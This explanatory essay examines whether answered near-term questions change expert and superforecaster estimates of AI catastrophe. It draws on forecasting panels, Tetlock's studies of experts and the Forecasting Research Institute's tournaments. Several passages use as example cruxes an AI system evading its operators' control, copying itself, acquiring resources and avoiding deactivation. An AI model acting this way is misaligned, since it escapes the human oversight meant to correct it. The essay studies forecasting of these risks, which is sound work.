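# Do settled questions change expert views of AI risk? Evidence from repeated forecasting panels

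## What it means for an answered question to change a risk estimate

In forecasting studies of AI risk, researchers ask people who know the technology, or who are unusually good at forecasting, how likely AI is to cause a defined catastrophe by a set date, often 2100. The probability each person gives is a *risk estimate*.

Nobody can score these estimates yet. Someone who forecasts rain finds out the next day, and after a few hundred forecasts anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. A forecast for 2100 gives no such feedback during the forecaster's career, and if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to score it.

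Estimates of AI risk differ a lot. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with two main kinds of participant. *Domain experts* are people recruited for their professional knowledge of the subject. *Superforecasters* are generalists who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* that the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, that the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, and that extensive debate brought the two groups little closer.

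One way to make progress before 2100 is to find questions that will be answered sooner and that bear on the distant one. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate of a larger question, here the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for a narrower set of cruxes, those that will be answered by 2030 and that participants expect to change their 2100 estimates the most. Once those questions are answered, researchers can ask the same people for new estimates and see whether they changed as those people had predicted.

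### One forecaster and one crux

Marta, an invented forecaster who works on machine learning, puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. In 2026 a survey team asks her what could happen by the end of 2030 that would change her estimate. She picks the question of whether a government or an AI company will confirm that an AI system kept itself running for 30 days on computers outside its operators' control.

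The survey team has to write down in advance who must confirm the event, what counts as running, and when the question closes. A question's *resolution* is the point at which it gets a definite answer under those rules. Real questions often rely on published measurements for this reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) included a question about the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs for it, that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figures come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and METR published a new measurement on 8 May, while the survey was still open. So some panelists can learn about the answer long before the formal resolution, and even in the middle of a survey round.

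Marta now gives the team two more estimates of the risk, 14% if the answer to her crux turns out to be yes and 2% if it turns out to be no. Each is a *conditional forecast*, a probability stated on the assumption that some other event does or does not happen. Published surveys contain conditional forecasts too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the largest economies to stay about the same.

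Marta's numbers have to fit together. Write U for the catastrophe and C for a yes on the crux. Then

P(U) = P(C) · P(U|C) + P(not C) · P(U|not C)

where P(U|C) means the probability of U given that C happens. The catastrophe either comes in a world where the crux resolved yes or in one where it resolved no, and the formula adds up the two routes. Marta thinks a yes is 25% likely, so her overall risk is 0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.035 + 0.015 = 0.05, which is the 5% she started with.

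Survey respondents don't always manage this. If Marta had called a yes 50% likely and left her other answers alone, the right-hand side would come to 8%, and she would have given two different risk estimates. The researchers would then have to decide which one to use as the baseline for measuring later changes in her view.

When the numbers are consistent, subtraction gives the *predicted update*. A yes should raise Marta's estimate by 9 percentage points (from 5% to 14%), and a no should lower it by 3 (from 5% to 2%). The *observed update* is the change the team finds when it asks her again after the crux resolves. If it resolves yes and she says 9% in 2031, her observed update is 4 points, less than half the predicted one.

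Marta is not necessarily being stubborn. Her 14% was an average over all the ways the world might look if the answer were yes, and by 2031 she is living in just one of them. She may also have seen safety research go better than she had feared. Cruxes tend to be correlated, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it did not ask its participants about those correlations and so cannot know how they would update on several answers at once. Or Marta may have forgotten what she said in 2026, or never meant the 14% very precisely.

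### Why the expected movement is zero

Before the answer arrives, Marta cannot expect her estimate to rise or fall on average. She sees a 25% chance of a 9-point rise and a 75% chance of a 3-point fall, so the expected change is 0.25 × 9 − 0.75 × 3 = 0. By the identity above, the same is true for any consistent numbers she picks. If she expected to be more worried, on average, in 2031, she would already have a reason to be more worried now.

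The change is zero only on average over the two possible answers. Once she learns the answer, her estimate moves by either 9 points or 3. The expected size of the move, ignoring its direction, is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.5 points. Researchers who rank cruxes use a measure built on this idea, the value of information (VOI). They also use the value of discrimination (VOD), which measures how much an answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's estimates.

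Three versions of Marta, all with a 5% risk estimate, give a sense of what this implies:

| Version of the crux | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) | Change after yes | Change after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's crux | 25% | 14% | 2% | +9 points | −3 points |
| A rare, alarming event | 5% | 24% | 4% | +19 points | −1 point |
| Not a crux for her | 25% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The rare event makes updates hard to observe. It would nearly quintuple her estimate if it happened, but she thinks that 19 times out of 20 it won't, and then she should lower her estimate by only one point. A drop that small is hard to distinguish from carelessness or rounding. A panel can therefore follow a dramatic crux for years and record almost no change, even if every panelist updates correctly.

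The average change of zero also depends on Marta's own probability of a yes. A colleague who thinks a yes is 60% likely will expect Marta's estimate to rise by 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 points on average. When a whole panel follows the same crux, everyone gets the same answer, so the individual changes need not cancel out. A rise in the average estimate after one yes therefore does not by itself show that the panel was too complacent before.

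### Surprise, inaccuracy and changed estimates

Suppose the crux resolves yes. Commentators might report that the answer surprised Marta, that her forecast was inaccurate, or that she has changed her mind about the risk. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

How much the answer should surprise her depends only on P(C), the probability she gave to a yes. She gave it 25%, so a yes should surprise her mildly. If she had given it 2%, a yes should have surprised her a lot.

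It is much harder to tell from one question whether she was inaccurate, because events with a 25% chance should happen about a quarter of the time. If she gives 25% to forty questions and ten of them resolve yes, those ten answers surprised her, but her probabilities were still accurate. One yes after a forecast of 1% would be stronger evidence against her, though a careful researcher would still want more questions.

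Whether the answer should change Marta's risk estimate depends on the difference between her two conditional forecasts. In the bottom row of the table the two are equal, so that version of Marta can be badly wrong about how fast AI systems improve and still have no reason, given her own forecasts, to think catastrophe more or less likely. An answer she expected can also change her estimate. If her original crux resolves no, the answer she thought most likely, her risk estimate should fall from 5% to 2%.

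When experts turn out to have underestimated AI progress, we learn how accurate they were, but not whether they now consider AI more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute says it "remains open" whether, and how much, outsiders should trust one camp's estimate for 2100 if that camp proves mostly right about AI in 2030.

### Why the same people have to answer twice

Researchers can observe an update only if the same person answers twice. They can get both answers from a *panel*, a fixed group of people surveyed repeatedly. Each round is a *wave*, and the *matched sample* is the panelists who answered the same question in both waves being compared. The alternative is a repeated cross-section, in which researchers ask a newly drawn sample the same question each time.

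The best-known repeated cross-section comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One question asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) explain how they turn the answers into a date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. That year was 2060 in the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents in all, and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778.

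AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the new date as 2042, based on 1,580 respondents after screening. The group that answered in December 2024 gave a date five years earlier than the group that answered in October 2023, but this does not show that individual researchers changed their forecasts.

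A survey's average forecast can change even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose half the researchers in a field say 2035 and the other half say 2059, for an average of 2047. A year later they all hold the same views, but the people who say 2035 now make up 71% of those who reply, so the average falls to 2042. The average can also stay the same when everyone changes their mind, as it would if half the field doubled its estimates and the other half cut theirs by the same amount.

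A changed sample probably doesn't account for most of the large 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. AI Impacts also takes good precautions. According to its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, it writes to every author it can reach at the chosen venues, keeps the topic vague in the invitation, and uses almost identical questions each time.

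The five-year shift in the HLMI forecast between the 2023 and 2024 surveys is harder to interpret. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and Portfolio reports the researchers' warning that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. If those employees expect HLMI sooner than academics do, their absence would make the true shift larger than five years, but the two averages don't show by how much.

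Some people have presumably taken the survey more than once, as AI Impacts acknowledges. But researchers can measure individual change only by linking each person's answers across the years, and the published comparisons of headline dates are between whole samples.

The same limit applies to the risk estimates, where it matters more. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date came 13 years closer, but the average probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction fell from 14% to 9%, according to Grace and colleagues. Between 2023 and 2024, the date came closer again, and the median answer to a related question, on human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, rose from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio. The Czech site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, also gives 10% as the median for December 2024. The two intervals seem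 to give opposite answers on whether researchers worry more when they expect powerful AI sooner. To find out, we would need to know whether the people who shortened their timelines also raised their risk estimates.

The doubled median also overstates how much the answers changed. In 2023, about 47% of respondents to that question gave at least a 10% chance. In 2024, across all three versions of the question, 51% did. Because many people answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half. A matched sample would show whether a few people crossed the 10% threshold or many people changed their estimates.

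*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists the AI Impacts surveys alongside the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year repeated survey that FRI launched in 2025, and warns that expert surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. A skewed sample biases the estimated level of risk in both repeated cross-sections and matched samples. In a repeated cross-section, it can also produce a false change in the estimate if the skew differs from one year to the next. A matched sample compares the same people's answers over time, so the skew can't create a change by itself, though these people may still react to news differently from everyone else.

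A panel also has to keep the wording of its questions fixed. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year in which HLMI reaches a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the first wording put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. That gap is wider than the change between any two consecutive rounds. AI Impacts can still compare its rounds because it uses both wordings every time. Researchers who rephrased a question between waves could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for a change of mind.

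Even a perfect panel supplies only the observed update. If nobody had asked Marta in 2026 for her 14% and her 2%, the team would see in 2031 that she had gone from 5% to 9%, but would have no earlier prediction of hers to compare the change with. The answer to her crux might have changed her estimate, or anything else she had read in those five years might have.

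## Earlier studies of experts whose forecasts were settled

The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared how political experts were predicted to update their beliefs with how they actually did. In a public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled how advisers on the left and the right had rationalised their wrong predictions about Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the collapse of the Soviet Union. He called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

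Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a long project in which specialists forecast political events inside and outside their own fields. Most of the questions had answers within one, three or five years, according to *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that reuses some of the data. Tetlock could therefore go back to the experts and ask what they now thought.

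### Betting on a worldview

Tetlock calls one part of the project a study of "reputational bets". The bet is on an expert's general view of how some part of the world works, for example that the Soviet system was stable. Nobody can score a view like that directly, any more than a risk estimate for 2100, but it does make some checkable events more likely than others. The procedure has four steps:

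1. The expert says how confident they are in their own view, compared with a rival view.
2. They give the probability of some event, assuming their own view is right.
3. They give the probability of the same event, assuming the rival view is right.
4. After the outcome, the researcher asks again how confident they are in their own view.

Viktor, an invented specialist on the Soviet Union, is forecasting in 1988 whether the country will collapse by 1993. (Tetlock's experts made predictions of this kind, according to *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, a Bet On It blog post on the 1999 paper behind this part of the book.) Viktor is 80% confident that the Soviet system is stable and gives the rival view, that it is brittle, the other 20%. He thinks a collapse is 20% likely if the system is stable and 80% likely if it is brittle.

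The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Write V for Viktor's view, R for the rival view and D for the collapse. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives

P(V|D) = P(V) · P(D|V) / [P(V) · P(D|V) + P(R) · P(D|R)]

which is 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Viktor should drop from 80% to 50%, a fall of 30 points. If the Soviet Union had survived past 1993, the same formula would have taken him up to about 94%, a rise of only 14 points. He was already confident, so he had more to lose than to gain.

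This calculation works only if one of the two views is right. If Viktor privately gives some weight to a third view, the calculation needs a third term, and a researcher who omits that term will get the prescribed movement wrong.

Marta, the invented forecaster from the previous section, gave her answers in a different form from Viktor's. She said directly that her risk estimate would be 14% after a yes, whereas the researcher has to calculate Viktor's new estimate from his answers. The two forms contain the same information. Marta's answers imply a 70% chance of a yes on her crux if the catastrophe is coming and about 23% if it isn't, and Bayes' rule combines those figures with her starting estimate of 5% to give 14%. But falling short of the expected change means something slightly different in each case, because Viktor may not have noticed what his numbers implied, while Marta stated the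 figure herself.

### How far the losers moved

Tetlock sorted his experts by thinking style. "Hedgehogs" explain events through one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas, tolerate counterarguments and hedge their forecasts. According to Collins's book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, when an outcome surprised them, foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 19%. In some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way, becoming more confident in a view after evidence against it.

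If Viktor were an average fox, he would drop from 80% to about 62%. If he were an average hedgehog, he would drop only to about 74%, and someone who talked to him before and after the collapse might not notice any change.

The gap between 59% and 19% may overstate how differently the two groups behaved, because people who hedge their forecasts commit themselves to smaller updates. If a fox should move 10 points and a hedgehog 30, and both move 6, the fox has made 60% of the required update and the hedgehog 20%. Hedgehogs would still be updating less than their forecasts committed them to, but the boldness of those forecasts might be as much the cause as stubbornness afterwards.

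These shares also can't distinguish experts who update too little in general from those who resist bad news, because both shares cover experts who had been surprised. The first group would also move too little after being proved right, while the second would move the full 14 points or more.

Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) draws on studies that followed experts' reactions as events seemed to confirm or contradict their conditional forecasts. Experts tended to be overconfident and to hold on to their beliefs. These tendencies were stronger among those who strongly preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions, which fits the distinction between hedgehogs and foxes.

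Political camp seems to matter much less than thinking style. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together researchers who disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists or neither are more rigid. Of 44 ways to measure rigidity, the only one they all accepted was how far people shift their beliefs towards new evidence. Across two US studies with 6,181 participants, conservatives shifted less than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Extremism had similarly small effects. The participants were members of the public responding to evidence about political statements and had no failed forecasts of their own to explain, so the result applies only loosely to experts. It is still a reason not to assume in advance that experts who are worried about AI will be more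 stubborn than those who aren't, or the reverse.

### When "almost" is a good excuse

According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), numerical forecasts put the losing side under pressure either to admit its mistakes or to trivialise them. The paper names two classic defences, the "close-call counterfactual", in which the expected event almost happened, and "off-on-timing", in which it will still happen, only later. A summary of Tetlock's book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, adds bad luck as another defence.

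All of these can be true. In terms of Bayes' rule, the expert is usually asking to change one of the probabilities in steps 2 and 3 after seeing the outcome, and the arithmetic shows how much that change would affect the updated probability.

Suppose Viktor says that the Soviet Union very nearly survived, and that even a brittle system had only a 40% chance of collapsing by 1993, not the 80% he gave earlier. Even if we accept this excuse in full, his confidence in his original view should still fall by 13 points, to 67% instead of 50%. The excuse is legitimate to the extent that he has evidence for it, such as records of how close the decisive moments were, and would have accepted it from the other side. If he would have claimed more than a partial victory had the Soviet Union barely held together, he is using the excuse to defend himself.

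The timing excuse is easier to check, because an honest forecast already takes timing into account. Elena, another invented expert, is 50% confident in a view on which a regime has an 80% chance of falling by a deadline. On the rival view, the chance is 20%. The regime survives past the deadline, so her confidence should fall to 20%, but she says that it is only a matter of time. If she had thought so all along, the chance of a fall by the deadline on her view should have been lower, perhaps 40%, and her confidence would have had to fall only to 43%. Her excuse is a good one if her earlier forecasts put real weight on later dates. If she thinks of it only afterwards, she is defending her view, and this is clearer if she won't name a new deadline.

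Bad luck is the weakest of these reasons for not changing a view. Events with a 20% chance do happen, but Viktor's 20% already allowed for that, which is why his confidence in his view should fall to 50% and not to zero. Luck is a fair reply to someone who says his view is now refuted. A second, independent loss at the same odds should lower his confidence to 20%.

Many of the forecasts were conditional, so experts could also reply that the condition was never met. An expert who said that a country's economy would recover if its reforms continued was not proved wrong if the government dropped the reforms. This reply is fully legitimate when the condition was clear enough in advance for an opponent to agree that it was not met. Experts on dangers can also reply that it was better to overestimate the threat than to underestimate it. That may be a good reason for having taken precautions, but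 it has no effect on how likely the danger is, so it cannot justify leaving a probability unchanged.

### Supposing a fact and learning it

Viktor and Elena have reputations to protect, but even people who don't may fail to end up with the beliefs they predicted they would hold, because it is hard to imagine knowing something you don't know. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested this in three experiments with 140 Princeton undergraduates, reported in *Updating* and also published in the journal *Cognition*.

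The first two experiments used decks of 20 cards, each showing a dog or a duck and a green or a yellow square. The experimenter showed the participant every card for about half a second, too briefly to count them, and the participant then shuffled the deck and drew one card face down. Half the participants learned part of what was on their card. For example, the experimenter uncovered a green square and asked for the probability that the animal was a dog. The other half saw no part of their card and gave the probability of a dog supposing that the square was green. In one deck, 9 of the 11 green cards showed dogs, so both groups should have said about 82%. The researchers matched each person who supposed with one who learned, and asked both the same questions.

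The third experiment used one-time events. Participants estimated whether Bill Clinton had won (or lost) a swing state in the 1992 presidential election, given his result in a second swing state. Those who learned the second state's result saw the real one on a website, while those who supposed it only imagined it.

| Experiment | Measure of error | Learned | Supposed | Pairs in which the learner did better |
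|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cards | Distance from the true probability | 9 points | 16 points | 16 of 20 |
| 2. Cards, new decks | Distance from the true probability | 13 points | 21 points | 16 of 20 |
| 3. Election | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 17 of 20 |

The people who supposed an election result did no better than someone who answers 50% to every question, which gives a squared error of 0.25. In the third experiment, a control group estimated the second state's result without hearing about any other state, and gave 51% on average. The people who supposed a result gave 53%, only slightly higher, and the people who learned one gave 64%.

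Zhao and colleagues conclude that supposing something is true changes people's other beliefs less than learning it does. They suggest that people cannot simulate really believing the supposed fact. As an example, they ask whether you could predict your other beliefs if lions turned up in your neighbourhood.

The card experiments support the narrower conclusion that learners were more accurate. The people supposing gave more extreme probabilities than the learners in the first experiment, but less extreme ones in the second. The two groups' average answers hardly differed, but the right answers would average about 50% anyway, because the researchers chose at random whether to ask about, say, a dog or a duck.

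The claim about impact therefore rests mostly on the election experiment, which had 20 people in each group. Those who learned also saw a new real result in each of five rounds, so by the last round they knew a fair amount about how Clinton did in swing states in general, which could explain some of the difference. All three experiments also used separate groups for supposing and learning. A panel asks the same person both questions, and that person may remember the first answer and try to be consistent with it.

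The wording of the supposition also matters. *Four Approaches to Supposition*, by Eva, Shear and Fitelson, distinguishes indicative suppositions ("if this is the case") from subjunctive ones ("if this were the case"). If Marta supposes in the indicative that an AI system does escape its operators' control, she should also infer that AI systems are more capable, and safeguards weaker, than she had thought. If she supposes in the subjunctive that one were to escape, she might add only the escape and keep the rest of her picture of the world fixed. Her update after a real escape should match her indicative forecast, so a survey that asked for the subjunctive forecast would compare her update with the wrong prediction.

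### What this suggests for a panel on AI risk

The two lines of research imply opposite predictions for Marta. If she behaves like Tetlock's surprised experts, she will move less than she predicted. After a yes, she would rise to about 10% at the foxes' rate or about 7% at the hedgehogs' rate, instead of the full 9 points to 14%. The rise to 7% would be hard to distinguish from rounding. But if she is like the students in the election experiment, her 14% was too low because she couldn't imagine how a confirmed escape would feel, and she may end up well above it.

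Both could be true of the same person. An observed update of exactly 9 points might then mean that she updated perfectly, or that she underestimated the impact beforehand and resisted it afterwards. If the two effects carry over to AI, the clearest sign should be a difference between people on opposite sides of the question. Those whose view the answer supports would have no reason to resist it and might update more than they predicted, while those whose view it contradicts would be more likely to update less than they predicted.

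There is good reason to doubt that these results fully apply to AI risk. The questions put to political experts usually resolved within five years. Some AI cruxes resolve as quickly, but their link to a catastrophe in 2100 is itself a guess. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call the proxies for such long-run outcomes elusive. Even Tetlock's own project included some slow questions, which he asked in 1988 and 1997, about changes to national borders and to the list of nuclear powers. Those became fully resolvable only in 2022. An AI expert whose forecast on a crux was wrong can reasonably say that the crux was a poor proxy, and it may be a long time before anyone can show otherwise.

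Many AI developments also arrive gradually. Zhao and colleagues note that experience often makes people more confident without making them certain, and point to a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for such cases. Suppose that by 2029 partial evidence has raised Marta's probability of a yes from 25% to 60%. Under Jeffrey's rule, her risk estimate should already be 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 2% = 9.2%. When the crux formally resolves yes a year later, her estimate should rise by only the remaining 4.8 of the original 9 points. A researcher who compared her answers just before and just after the resolution could think she was reluctant to update, even though she had updated correctly. Disputes over vague events make updates even harder to interpret, since people who disagree about whether an AI system really "escaped" have not learned the same fact.

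The participants also differ. Tetlock's experts were specialists in late-20th-century politics, and the students in the supposing experiments had no stake in the answers. An AI panel includes people who build the technology or have argued publicly about its dangers, which could make them more defensive. It may also include superforecasters, and Karger and colleagues suggest that people who do well in existential-risk tournaments are likely to be those who keep revising their short-range beliefs. Both the 19% and the 59% may therefore be poor guides to how such a group would behave.

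## 2022–2024: Searching for questions that would change minds about AI risk

In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters argued about threats to humanity, to see whether their views would converge. According to an overview that Hadshar wrote with FRI, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each team read another team's forecasts and arguments and could revise its own. FRI rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

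The arguments changed few minds. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For human extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Yet the two groups often agreed about the near future of AI. Even their forecasts of when an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad were only five years apart (2030 for the experts and 2035 for the superforecasters), and both proved too late. Where the groups agree about the next few years, events in those years will do little to show which group is right about the risk by 2100.

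Some people blamed the continued disagreement on the choice of participants. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, better-informed people with more time should have moved closer to agreement.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

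FRI tested this in April and May 2023 through an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's mind. Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI, recommended a $150,000 grant for the project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what 22 participants did over eight weeks.

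Eleven of them were "skeptics", who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%, and found them partly through recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff.

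Everyone forecast the same main question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The skeptics began with background reading on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for "flash" forecasts of about ten minutes each. It also wrote four questions more carefully and asked for about an hour's work on each.

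| Group | Median hours worked | Median risk, start | Median risk, end | Mean risk, start | Mean risk, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction.

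The remaining gap does not seem to come mainly from misunderstanding. In a survey at the end, each group could list most of the other's best arguments. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the project pointed out that the skeptics had missed the concerned group's argument that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics' own leading argument was the opposite, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

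### Why some participants moved

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed this to political and public reactions to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators had begun to respond. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, citing a shift in public awareness that had led to a public statement by most of the field's leading figures.

Of the other three, one went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. Another had looked again at how often early humans wiped out related species and found that it happened less often than expected. The last gave no reason.

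The project's best-known result, a fall in the concerned group's median from 25% to 20%, reflects one person's change of view. With eleven people in the group, the median was the middle person's answer, and the same participant was in the middle at the start and at the end. That participant lowered their forecast because influential people had taken the risk more seriously than expected.

Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs (another corrected a typing error). One doubled their estimate, partly because they realised that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed later. Another doubled theirs because most people's estimates were higher. A third, while discussing whether they would change their forecast in the next seven years, put the chance at about 50% and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. They concluded that their current forecast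 must be too low and multiplied it by ten. They were applying the rule that the expected change in a person's forecast should be zero, which few people do unprompted.

The concerned participants' revisions also allow a comparison of predicted and observed updates. When FRI asked about particular AI policies, these participants often expected to change their estimates very little. The median concerned participant expected no change from a US law requiring tests of AI systems before deployment. Yet within weeks, three concerned participants had lowered their estimates because of policy attention. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions and revisions seem inconsistent. The comparison is rough because nobody had asked what a general surge of attention would do, but it fits the suggestion by Zhao and colleagues that people react more strongly to learning something than to supposing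 it.

### How to score a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much an answer should change a person's mind. They measured this change using logarithms because percentage points would give more weight to people with high estimates, and they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

Under a *log score*, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The value of information (VOI) is the improvement in this score on the main question that a person should expect from learning the answer to the crux. For two probabilities p and q, define

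KL(p, q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it gives the expected gain from using p instead of q when p is right. Then, with U for the catastrophe and C for a yes on the crux,

VOI = P(C) · KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) · KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

The most valuable possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. Its VOI is −P(U) · log P(U) − P(not U) · log P(not U). With base-10 logarithms, this is 0.244 for someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and only 0.0034 for someone who gives it a 0.1% chance, who is already nearly sure of the answer. A crux's "percent of max" is its VOI divided by this maximum.

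Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with two imaginary participants, each of whom thinks a yes on their own crux is 20% likely:

| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| After a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| After a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Average size of the change | 7.5 points | 0.9 points |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Percent of max | 5.2% | 9.5% |

For the concerned participant, a yes lowers the risk forecast from 25% to 6.2%, and a no raises it to 29.7%. KL(6.2%, 25%) is 0.0536 and KL(29.7%, 25%) is 0.0025, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127, and dividing by 0.244 gives 5.2%. The skeptic's forecast moves by far fewer percentage points, but the skeptic started with much less uncertainty and resolves a larger share of it.

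Rosenberg and colleagues chose these numbers to match the real participants. The median score for each person's most informative question was 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. Marta's invented crux, which would move her from 5% to either 14% or 2%, would score about 12%, higher than the best question the typical participant in either group had found after weeks of looking.

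A crux can matter a great deal to one person without bringing two people closer. The value of discrimination (VOD) therefore compares two people's disagreement now with the disagreement to expect after the answer. For estimates a and b, write D for KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), which combines what each person would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. Then

VOD = D now − [P(C) · D after a yes + P(not C) · D after a no]

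The two people usually also disagree about P(C), so Rosenberg and colleagues combine their estimates by converting each probability to odds, taking the geometric mean and converting the result back. A positive VOD marks a *convergent* crux, which should reduce the disagreement, and a negative VOD marks a *divergent* one. Here "percent of max" means the share of their current disagreement that the answer should remove.

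In an ideal case, Alice puts the risk from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI greatly speeds up economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so learning the answer would remove about 99% of their disagreement.

### The strongest shared crux

The real participants found nothing close to this. Their best convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), or a project with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective plans for copying themselves without human help, acquire the resources they need, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". The evaluators must demonstrate these abilities in real-world conditions or close simulations, using their own standards of effectiveness. If several projects disagree, a panel of experts determines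 the majority view.

FRI had asked for both a flash forecast and an in-depth forecast on this question. One of the two versions was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next question on the list, about AI writing and deploying better AI software without permission, was the most convergent crux for only seven pairs.

The widely quoted figure of 5% comes from the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael:

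| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would push Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly react, while a no would bring them closer. The combined probability of a yes is only about 22%, and the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the 22.7-point gap and get 21.48 points. Strictly, the 5.35% is a reduction on the logarithmic scale, and averaging the two possible later gaps in ordinary percentage points gives about 21.7. The expected narrowing is roughly one point either way.

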